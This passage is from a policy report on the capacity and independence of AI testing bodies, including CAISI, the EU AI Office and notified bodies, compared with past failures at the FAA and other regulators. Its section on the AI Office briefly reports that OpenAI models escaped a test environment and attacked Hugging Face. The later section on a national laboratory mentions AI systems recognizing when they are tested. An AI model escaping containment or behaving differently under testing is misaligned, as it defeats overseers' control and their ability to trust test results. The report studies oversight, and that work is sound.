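If Lutnick sent the export-control letter because of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, that would be a serious misuse of his power over a company. It would be interference with CAISI only if he also changed what the centre did or concluded. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 two weeks later are some evidence against that motive, since OpenAI was not part of the quarrel. The evidence is weaker because the government only made a request to OpenAI, whereas it gave Anthropic an order.

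CAISI's lack of authority also makes the absence of proven interference less reassuring, because officials who can ignore a finding have little need to alter it. Bills before Congress would give CAISI a firmer legal position, but if its findings ever triggered a delay or a restriction, companies and politicians would have more reason to try to change them.

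## Certification under the EU AI Act

Unlike CAISI, notified bodies can keep a product off the market by withholding a certificate it needs. For AI, this power is mostly theoretical. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but countries were slow to set up the system for appointing notified bodies, and in July 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the rules these bodies are supposed to check compliance with.

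### How an AI system gets a certificate

Each EU country names a notifying authority to decide which organisations are competent to certify AI systems. Testing companies apply to it, often with proof from an accreditation body that their staff and procedures are good enough. If the authority is satisfied with a company's expertise and independence, it designates the company as a notified body, specifies what the company may assess, and informs the Commission and the other EU countries. A notified body might be allowed to assess emotion recognition, for example, but not AI in lifts.

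European standards organisations write technical standards that turn the Act's general requirements into detailed ones. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, and a standard can define how to test for that. A standard becomes "harmonised" once the Commission accepts it and publishes a reference to it. A system that meets a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. Companies can comply without a harmonised standard, but they have to prove compliance some other way.

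The company that provides the AI system applies to a notified body and pays for the assessment. The body examines the technical documentation and the company's quality-control procedures, and issues a certificate if the system complies.

Many high-risk systems will never be assessed by a notified body. The Act treats a system as high-risk if its purpose falls in one of eight sensitive areas, such as employment or law enforcement, or if it has a safety role in a product that needs an outside check under other EU laws. Within the eight areas, only biometric systems can require assessment by a notified body, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act.

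| AI system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers | The company that provides it |
| Remote face recognition or emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards |
| AI in a medical device that needs a notified body's approval | The notified body that assesses the device |
| AI in a product whose own law lets the manufacturer rely on standards | The manufacturer, if it has also applied standards covering all the AI requirements |
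| AI in machinery | Whoever machinery law requires, because the EU is moving the AI requirements into that law |

Delays to harmonised standards therefore increase the demand for certifiers. Without a harmonised standard to apply, a provider of face recognition cannot assess its own system and must have a notified body assess it.

### Where the process stalled

EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. Three months earlier, Kroet reported in *Three months before deadline, EU countries not ready for AI oversight* that at least half had not made clear who would check AI systems already on sale. An AI Office official told Kroet that about 95 per cent of countries had chosen a structure but that some parliaments might not approve it in time. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of countries' plans, found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Medtech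 Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some countries were also late in appointing the authorities that designate certifiers.

By April 2026, only six of the 27 countries had completed or nearly completed the appointments, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Member State Transposition Status Tracker 2026* (2026). Three more were waiting for final adoption, and the other 18, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, were further behind. The tracker is unsigned and may understate progress. It does not count Denmark among the nine most advanced countries, although Kroet had reported almost a year earlier that Denmark had designated its digital agency. Even if the tracker is wrong about four of the 18, the remaining 14 would still be a majority.

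The standards were late too. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN-CENELEC, the main European standards organisations, to finish them by August 2025. In April 2025 CEN-CENELEC said the work would continue into 2026 (Kroet, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). Finished drafts would still need editing, an assessment by the Commission, consultations and votes.

The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk; a senior official had said the week before that it needed more time to give companies legal certainty, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. Its guidelines on how to designate notified bodies were unfinished in November 2025, 15 months after the Act entered into force. It took EU lawmakers until July 2026 to add a common list of codes for describing what each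 body could assess. Countries that wanted to designate certifiers early had to do so without much of the guidance they needed.

Few companies had made much progress by then. In March 2026 the testing company DEKRA announced that it was the first to obtain accreditation for assessing biometric AI under the Act, according to Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*. The Dutch Accreditation Council had confirmed DEKRA's competence, but a company becomes a notified body only when a notifying authority designates it.

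Team-NB, the association of Europe's medical-device certifiers, says the designation process for medical AI may not start until early 2027. If so, no certifier could obtain this designation in 2026, however competent its staff.

### What the postponement changed

Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the eight sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these rules would have applied.

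The delay of 12 or 16 months will affect some systems for much longer. A system that goes on sale before the new starting date does not have to comply afterwards unless its design changes significantly. A company could launch a recruitment system in November 2027 and sell the same design for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for use by public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

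The regulation also makes it easier to appoint certifiers. An organisation can often apply once to become a notified body under both the AI Act and another product law, and can reuse documents from earlier designations. Existing notified bodies for products such as medical devices can assess AI in those products straight away if an earlier check covered the AI Act's main requirements for independence and competence. They must apply for a full AI designation by 28 January 2028.

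This shortcut may end too early. The regulation's preamble describes the temporary power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it six months before the rules for AI in products take effect. The binding article sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power. A notified body that applied in time but was still waiting in summer 2028 might not know whether it could issue a certificate.

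### Lack of readiness or political pressure

The EU said it postponed the rules because the standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. Team-NB agrees that the system is unprepared but blames lawmakers, saying they left almost two years "largely unused".

Team-NB's members have a commercial interest in easier designation, and Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that the association has also asked for help with their rising costs. But the record of missed deadlines does not depend on Team-NB's account.

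Others emphasise politics. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, the New York Times conducted more than 20 interviews and reported that fears about Europe's competitiveness had slowed the Act. The European Commission was open about this motive. Its proposal for the postponement, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), described a wider programme to make Europe more competitive by reducing regulation, and estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million.

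| Date | Missed deadlines and warnings | Political demands and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | A Dutch regulator warns that time is running out for the standards | |
| February 2025 | | US Vice President JD Vance warns against excessive AI regulation at a summit in Paris |
| April 2025 | CEN-CENELEC says the standards will run into 2026 | |
| July 2025 | | The heads of more than 40 European companies ask for a two-year pause |
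| August 2025 | The deadlines for standards and national authorities pass | |
| November 2025 | | The Commission proposes the postponement |
| February 2026 | The Commission misses its deadline for guidelines | |
| 8 July 2026 | | Parliament and the Council adopt the regulation |
| Late July 2026 | | President Trump threatens the EU over a fine on Google |

CEN-CENELEC had admitted the delay to the standards three months before the companies' letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. Trump's threat, described in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), came too late to influence the regulation. But missed deadlines and political demands both preceded the Commission's proposal, so the dates don't rule out either technical incapacity or political interference as an explanation.

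The appointments still missing in April 2026 are weaker evidence of unreadiness than they seem. A postponement had been proposed five months earlier, and a government that expected it had less reason to hurry.

Lawmakers delayed the rules that depended on unfinished standards and missing certifiers. They kept the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, although the companies had asked for a pause in those too, and the Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026 as planned. The general-purpose rules weigh most heavily on American developers, so they would have been the obvious ones to delay if American pressure had been the main cause.

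Unreadiness only partly explains the postponement. A shortage of certifiers cannot justify delaying the rules for recruitment software, because providers assess that software themselves. Late standards are a better reason, though companies could have complied without them at greater cost and with less certainty. According to the preamble, keeping the original date was not worth the extra cost. That is a political judgement about how much cost to accept in return for earlier protection.

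The Commission originally proposed linking the starting dates to the availability of standards and other support. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, according to Legal 500. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but they fit the official explanation less well. If the standards are ready in March 2027, providers of recruitment software will still have nine months before the rules apply.

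The change also casts doubt on the Commission's reason for not doing an impact assessment. The Commission said there were no policy options that an assessment could meaningfully compare, but it could have compared a conditional start with a fixed one.

Lawmakers used the same regulation to narrow the definition of a safety component, weaken companies' duty to train their staff in AI, and reduce the information that some providers must register. None of these changes would help a standards committee finish sooner. They suggest that a lack of readiness made some delay hard to avoid, but that the wish for lighter regulation affected how long the delay was and which other changes lawmakers added.

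Even if competitiveness was the main motive, the postponement was political direction rather than interference. Parliament and the Council changed the law openly and published their reasons, and there is no evidence that a politician pressed a certifier to approve a particular system. The certifiers' main problem is that they do not yet have rules to apply, and most also lack the authority to apply them.

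### What happened after the medical-device reform

The EU has tried to improve its certifiers before. It adopted stricter rules for medical devices in 2017, after a notified body had certified the maker of defective breast implants. The new law required notified bodies to have more expertise and independence, and existing ones had to be designated again before they could issue certificates under it. This restricted the supply of certifiers just as many manufacturers needed new certificates. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of older devices more time, partly because the notified bodies lacked the capacity to assess all the devices.

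The queue for certification is still long. Europe's 51 active notified bodies for medical devices have an estimated 15,000 or more applications in progress, almost 300 each, according to *Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026), a company's press release. The release also cites a Commission survey in which 71 per cent of the bodies said that a product certificate took more than 13 months.

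These figures do not show how much of the queue the stricter rules caused, because the release gives no comparable figures from before 2017. Incomplete applications may be another cause. According to the release, an assessment takes only six to ten weeks of a reviewer's time, or 11 to 18 per cent of the 13 months, and most of the remainder is spent waiting for manufacturers to supply missing information. If so, hiring more reviewers would help less than getting complete applications.

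Conformo.ai sells software that checks applications for gaps, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation. But Team-NB has also warned that if the rules for AI are unclear, developers will submit incomplete applications and certifiers will have to review them again.

Judging by the medical-device figures, even the postponed date for AI in products, August 2028, may be too early. If designation starts in February 2027, 18 months will remain. Certification would take 13 of them, leaving authorities five months to designate the certifiers. If designation took a year, the first certificates would arrive around March 2029, seven months late.

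This is close to a worst case, because the temporary shortcut could let some existing bodies start sooner and most devices already on sale will be exempt. A shortage would affect newly designed devices most.

Strict requirements for certifiers may stop incompetent organisations from approving dangerous products, but if too few organisations qualify, lawmakers may delay the safety rules and leave every product without the new check. Speeding up assessments is also risky. From February 2027, EU law will set maximum times for certifying medical devices, and a certifier close to a deadline might ask fewer questions.

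### The AI Office's staff

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, do not need a certificate. Their developers must document them, and developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The AI Office can check compliance without a notified body, which is one reason the EU could begin enforcing these rules while certification was stalled.

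The Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave these figures in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36 people. At that size, the unit is slightly larger than CAISI and less than half the size of AISI.

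The Office took a long time to reach this size. In May 2024 the Commission expected it to have more than 140 staff when it opened the following month, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). It later had about 125, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, though it had attracted some leading specialists. The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND.

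AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people. In its 2025 proposal, the Commission estimated that the Office's new tasks, mainly supervising AI systems built on general-purpose models, would need 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. The remaining 38 match the number AP reported. If these are the same posts, the new staff will mostly do the new tasks and may help less with frontier models than it first appears.

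The safety and compliance units now have 71 people between them, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts to become available there in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. These posts may overlap with the 38. Even if all 40 are additional, the two units would have about 111 people. Lawfare reported that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

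The safety unit also lacked a permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on a Politico report. The Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, ran the unit in the meantime. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety.

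Specialists can make up for some of that. According to Mätzler, the Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The Commission has also named a 60-member panel of independent scientists to advise it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*.

### Its powers and its place in the Commission

Unlike CAISI and AISI, the AI Office can demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. If it has serious, well-founded concerns about a large-scale risk, it can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

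The law still leaves gaps. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor. The Act also mostly exempts testing before release, so when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it was unclear whether the Office would have had authority over the incident, even with its new powers.

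The 2026 regulation gave the Office stronger powers over some AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can inspect the company's premises, copy its records and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. The Office is also responsible for any outside certification these systems need, although it has to delegate the assessment to a notified body. This could create a conflict of interest, because the Office's investigation of a system already on sale might expose a mistake in a certificate issued on the Commission's behalf.

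The AI Office is part of the European Commission's department for digital policy, not an independent agency, and the Commission also expects it to promote AI innovation. Commissioners can therefore lawfully consider trade or competitiveness when they set its priorities. The 2026 regulation requires them to give it adequate resources, but the amount still depends on the normal budget process.

The Commission faces strong outside pressure. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. The fine shows that the Commission will sometimes punish an American company despite the risk of retaliation. It may be more cautious about AI, since Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided by late September whether to regulate AI more strictly, according to the New York Times report that Uuk summarised.

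So far the Office has mainly used its powers to request information. The companies it asked about missing training-data summaries had also stayed out of its informal talks, according to Mondaq. By early December the Office appeared not to have fined any developer under the AI Act or used its power to force access to a model.

Four months is too short to judge this record. Asking for documents before demanding access to a model is sensible, and investigations take time. Still, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from von der Leyen's own party, has said enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit group, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years.

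If enforcement remains slow, comparing cases could help explain why. Fear of American retaliation would delay cases against OpenAI, Anthropic and Google more than similar cases against Mistral, the leading French developer. But Mistral is the only comparable European company, so a difference in treatment might come from the facts of a single case.

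## What investigations of older safety regulators found

Most of the public evidence about AI testing bodies comes from press reports, official letters and what the bodies choose to publish. Investigators of older safety regulators have often had internal emails, test records and interviews as well. They could use this evidence to examine whether the staff could have found a danger, whether anyone did find it and was ignored, and whether fixing one cause alone would have changed the outcome.

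### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down, and the pilots could not regain control. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one of them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had approved the plane in March 2017.

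The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that drew on about 600,000 pages of records, two dozen formal interviews and information from whistleblowers. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a group of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities who examined the certification documents. The Department of Transportation OIG (2020), the internal watchdog of the FAA's parent department, compiled a timeline and later audited the certification.

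The FAA lets Boeing employees do much of its certification work. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, about 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that does this work, while the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 people, including 24 engineers. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing programme, and some of those staff were new. The FAA at first let Boeing accept about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans. It later delegated more of the work, including safety documents on MCAS that it had originally kept for itself.

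The review team believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. It wrote that staff shortages "may have" kept specialists out, which suggests a lack of capacity but does not establish it. The same certification process had also helped produce an excellent safety record, with one airline passenger killed in the United States in more than ten years, so a small office alone does not explain the failure.

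Additional FAA engineers would also have had to work from incomplete documents. The FAA did not examine MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the first crash. It then concluded that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood the software from Boeing's safety assessment (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*).

Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. That could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, Boeing staff were concerned that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They planned instead to describe it as an addition to an existing system,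 and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

A record from November 2012 shows that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test. No rule required Boeing to report it to the FAA, and the House committee found no evidence that anyone did.

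Other information reached the FAA but not the officials who needed it. In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it could move the plane's tail surface further at low speeds. Hours after approving the change, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, although FAA test pilots in another office did. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* quotes a similar finding from the inspector general's timeline.

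### Warnings about the 737 MAX

Some Boeing employees noticed the danger before the FAA approved the plane. In 2015 an employee authorised to act for the FAA asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. After a test flight in June 2016, an employee raised the problem of faulty readings again, but colleagues discounted it and nobody reported it to the FAA. This may be partly because Boeing required employees with FAA authority to try to settle questions internally first, and to submit a summary of any conversation with the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of those who responded said they perceived "undue pressure".

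The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts, but its examples concerned other parts of Boeing's planes. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing the Boeing 787's lithium batteries in a steel container. According to Collins, managers did not support the proposal and left the decision to Boeing's delegated staff, who decided against it. In January 2013, batteries on 787s caught fire or emitted smoke in two incidents. The FAA grounded the fleet and later required a steel container. An FAA expert had already identified the danger and a remedy, so the agency had the skill to prevent the fires.

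In December 2018, after the first MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A year later Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

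Bahrami also said he was not alarmed by what the FAA had learned about MCAS after the first crash, because the design relied on pilots to intervene. Boeing had also assumed that they would. An official who sincerely shares a company's mistaken belief may make the same decisions as one who wants to please the company.

The inspector general later examined the FAA's decision to wait three days after the second crash before grounding the plane. NBC San Diego reported that engineers in Seattle had recommended grounding it because the two crashes looked similar, but officials wanted to sort out the raw data first. One preliminary analysis suggested a 25 per cent chance of another accident within 60 days if nothing changed. If the risk was constant, the chance of an accident during the three-day delay was about 1.4 per cent.

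FAA managers may have rejected engineers' good advice to ground the Boeing 737 MAX because the agency's methods were poor. The inspector general concluded that the FAA's decision to wait for detailed data "aligned with its typical processes" and called those processes outdated, according to CNN (2023). *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* adds that the FAA had not updated its guidance on assessing such risks for more than a decade and lacked data on how pilots react to unusual situations.

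### What caused the FAA's failure

The House committee blamed the FAA's weak oversight on "regulatory capture". Its evidence included the overruled experts and a survey in which many FAA safety staff said their leaders cared too much about the industry's business goals. The minutes of the 2013 meeting also meet part of Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, because they show that Boeing intended to reduce scrutiny. But on MCAS itself, the minutes fit deception better than capture, because Boeing would have had less need to hide the software's importance from a regulator it already controlled.

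The Department of Transportation OIG put more emphasis on the process. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification procedure, but that the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in old models, which led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Capture by a manufacturer and poor procedure are both different from political interference.

Before the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, the small size of the FAA office and the pressure on Boeing's employees reinforced each other. The office depended on those employees, and the pressure discouraged them from reporting their doubts. One experienced FAA engineer who asked about the sensor, or one Boeing employee who reported the simulator test, might have prevented both crashes. FAA test pilots knew about the redesign, but this did not help because the officials responsible for training never learned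 of it. After the first crash, extra specialists would probably have made less difference, because the FAA had already estimated the danger and decided to wait for a fix.

### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission of the Diet, Japan's parliament, had the power to demand documents and interviewed more than 1,000 people. It concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made.

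According to the commission, both the regulator and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cause a total loss of power. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, far above the plant's defences, but it commissioned more research instead of building new ones. It gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure only four days before the disaster.

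The commission said that the industry had captured its regulators, partly because the power companies knew more about the technology. Years earlier, when the authorities decided that plants need not prepare for a long power failure, they had asked the companies to help write the justification. The regulator's lack of expertise made it more dependent on the industry, and it had less reason to resist the companies because it was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

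It is less clear whether stricter regulation would have prevented the meltdowns. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable. The majority reasoned that a sea wall designed for the predicted tsunami would probably not have stopped the real one, which was larger and came from a different direction. One of the four judges dissented, arguing that the regulator could also have required watertight protection for important equipment.

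The commission also thought the earthquake might have damaged safety equipment before the tsunami arrived. TEPCO and Japan's new nuclear regulator disputed this. If the commission was right, better tsunami protection alone might not have been enough.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system. After reports that unusually many implants had ruptured, French government inspectors visited the factory in 2010 and found evidence of the unapproved silicone. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that staff had hidden it from TÜV Rheinland's auditors. A French court convicted him of fraud in 2013.

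TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance and did not examine the company's business records or test the implants. A German patient argued in court that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. If that is right, auditors with a reason and the authority to check those documents could have found the fraud without rare scientific skill.

Courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland should have looked for problems. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies, which certify medical devices, had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland that year, but a Paris appeal court found the company negligent in 2021.

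An unannounced visit might have exposed the fraud even with no change in the auditors' training. The auditors might also have been more suspicious if they had been more independent of PIP, which paid for its own certification. But the certification could fail without political interference, and a better-funded certifier that made the same announced visits could also have missed the silicone.

### The US road-safety agency

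The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects in American cars, including cars with automated driving. In February 2025, job cuts under the Trump administration removed many of the specialists in its small automation office, according to press reports. Elon Musk led the cost-cutting effort behind the dismissals while also running Tesla, which NHTSA was investigating.

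The conflict of interest is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that anyone chose those specialists to protect Tesla. The cuts fell mainly on recently hired or promoted employees, who had less job protection. The automation office had many of them because it was set up only in 2023. An indiscriminate cut could therefore have damaged the office as much as one aimed at it.

Either way, a political decision reduced NHTSA's technical capacity. The agency still works on automated driving, and in October 2025 it opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that their driver-assistance software had broken traffic laws. But opening an investigation requires less specialist knowledge than finding the fault in the software.

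Unlike the other three cases, this one has no established failure to explain. Researchers could compare how long NHTSA took to finish automated-driving investigations before and after the cuts, using investigations of ordinary mechanical defects as a control. If only the automated-driving investigations slowed down, the loss of specialists would be a plausible cause. Emails about how officials chose whom to dismiss would be better evidence of their motive.

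### Which evidence settled the cases

Documents written before the disasters were the best evidence of who knew what, because the people who wrote them could not have tailored them to the outcome. Memories were less reliable. Bahrami told the House committee's staff that he recalled no conversation with Boeing about the MAX between the two crashes. Emails show that in January 2019 he agreed to a call with a senior Boeing official about the Lion Air crash, though it is unclear whether the call took place.

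Even investigators with strong legal powers did not get all the information they sought. The Senate Commerce Committee's investigation found that the Transportation Department's lawyers had failed to produce relevant documents and that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review. The House committee was still waiting for some FAA records 17 months after requesting them.

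| Evidence | What it helped to establish | Availability for AI testers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dated test results and internal drafts | Boeing knew in 2012 that a pilot might respond too slowly | The public has some final results but almost no internal drafts |
| Records of who received a warning | FAA test pilots knew about the MCAS redesign, but other officials did not | Almost none |
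| Testimony from named staff | FAA managers rejected the steel battery container | A few hearings with senior officials, but mostly anonymous accounts of CAISI |
| Physical evidence or repeated tests | PIP used unapproved silicone | Possible for models that anyone can download, but usually requires the developer's help for others |

Much of the missing evidence on AI testers probably exists, because CAISI and AISI must have test logs, drafts and correspondence about their findings. Congress or the Commerce Department's inspector general could ask for CAISI's records, and a parliamentary committee could ask for AISI's. All three could do so before a disaster, although the largest investigations of the FAA's work on the MAX began only after the second crash.

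Investigators might find it easier to establish from these records who changed a report than whether the original finding was right. Investigators of the MAX knew that MCAS was dangerous because two planes had crashed, whereas an AI model may be dangerous without having caused visible harm. To check an old finding, investigators of an AI regulator would need to rerun the tests on the same version of the model. They could do this with a model people have downloaded, but a closed model may be unavailable unless its developer has kept a copy.

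## Reforms that build technical capacity

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people. CAISI is smaller, so most proposals for improving it begin with funding and recruitment. More money and staff would mainly help it measure what models can do, and would do much less to get it access to a model, permission to publish, or the attention of the officials who decide on releases.

### What a larger budget would buy

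The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, made the most detailed estimate of what CAISI needs. It listed the tasks that the AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary had given the centre, estimated the staff each required, and spoke to members of leading evaluation organisations. It concluded that a "limited" CAISI that could run basic tests for the most serious risks would cost $26 million a year, while an "equipped" one that could carry out every task would cost $84 million.

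Of the $84 million, $24.6 million would go to developing tests and standards, $13.7 million to running the tests and following the industry, $10.2 million to sharing findings and working with companies and foreign standards bodies, and $3.5 million to bringing experts into government. The other $32 million would cover management, support staff, contractors, computing and overheads. At the institute's assumed cost of $350,000 per person, CAISI could employ roughly 190 people, about six times as many as now.

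The estimate's allowance for computing looks low. It is 8 per cent of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $6 million. If each attempt at a long hacking task costs $2,000, that would pay for testing only six models a year, with 50 attempts at each of ten tasks. AISI has a similar total budget but only about half as many employees, which leaves it more money for computing and outside research.

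The institute also expects CAISI's tests to last for years, so the engineers who build them can move on to other work. But AISI's Zero Energy test lasted only about two months, so CAISI would probably have to keep most of those engineers permanently.

Other estimates come with less explanation. The former State Department official writing in Just Security suggests $60 million. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the House bill on CAISI, expects the centre to need close to $100 million, and another House bill would provide $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

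| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Obernolte's bill | Roughly CAISI's present work, done somewhat better |
| $26 million | Institute for Progress, limited version | Basic tests and standards, and a small team for international work |
| $27 million | The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 | Faster tests of frontier models, and more work on Chinese models and on AI progress |
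| $60 million | Just Security | Regular evaluations, including of Chinese models |
| $84 million | Institute for Progress, equipped version | Every task in the AI Action Plan that concerns readiness for advanced AI |
| $100 million | Obernolte's own estimate | No breakdown |

The president's request is higher than the sum in Obernolte's bill, which is further evidence that the administration is not keeping CAISI short of money to silence it. The Commerce Department may not need to wait for Congress. The Institute for Progress says that NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over about 70 per cent of the agency's $1.1 billion research account and could move some of that money to CAISI. The $10 million cap in the 2026 spending agreement may make this harder.

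CAISI could not immediately make good use of a much larger budget. The EU's AI Office took about two years to reach its planned size, and CAISI was not recruiting in September.

### Pay, hiring powers and part-time experts

Obernolte's bill would let CAISI hire up to 15 technical experts at high executive pay rates, according to PolicyRisk. If those rates reached $250,600, the top of the executive scale in 2025, raising 15 people from the ordinary pay limit to that level would add about $830,000 a year in salaries. That is cheap, but each expert would still earn only about half the median pay of software engineers in the AI industry.

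Salvador and colleagues propose letting agencies hire up to 20 AI experts each, outside the normal pay range and hiring procedures, as the Pentagon already can. Hiring procedures are probably a smaller obstacle than pay, because agencies can already skip most of them for technical AI posts until 2028. Pay may not be the main obstacle either, since AISI has grown much larger than CAISI under almost the same salary limit.

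Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wants CAISI to recruit experts for "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. The US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, already places technologists in federal agencies for one or two years. It received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Recruits on short postings would bring CAISI recent knowledge of how companies build and test their models, but many would leave soon after learning how the centre works.

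Salvador and colleagues also propose a reserve of experts who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. That is half a working year, so 20 reservists would provide about as much labour as ten full-time staff. They would be most useful when companies release several models at once, as Anthropic and OpenAI did on 22 September. But the proposed pilot would be at the Pentagon, so CAISI would benefit only if the government extended it.

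### A national laboratory and shared resources

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a way around federal pay limits. A university, company or non-profit would run a laboratory under a long-term contract with the Department of Commerce, much as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. Commerce would set the goals, and the laboratory would decide how to meet them.

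A prototype laboratory with dozens of researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. Such a laboratory could study problems that a small body has little time for when it must test each new release, such as AI systems recognizing that they are being tested.

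Recent laboratories of this kind took about 18 months to set up. If Commerce announced this one in January 2027, it would open around mid-2028, and any tests planned at the start would probably be out of date by then. Federal rules also require the sponsoring agency to have enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work, so the laboratory could not replace CAISI.

Salvador and colleagues want the government to build or convert secure data centres for classified work, with at least 100,000 advanced chips, perhaps within 18 months. CAISI would need only a small share of the chips. Secure computing would let it run tests it cannot run on ordinary machines, and might make developers more willing to hand over unreleased models. But the plan relies on partnerships with large cloud companies, which would possibly part-own the data centres. The obvious candidates include Google and Microsoft, whose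 models CAISI tests.

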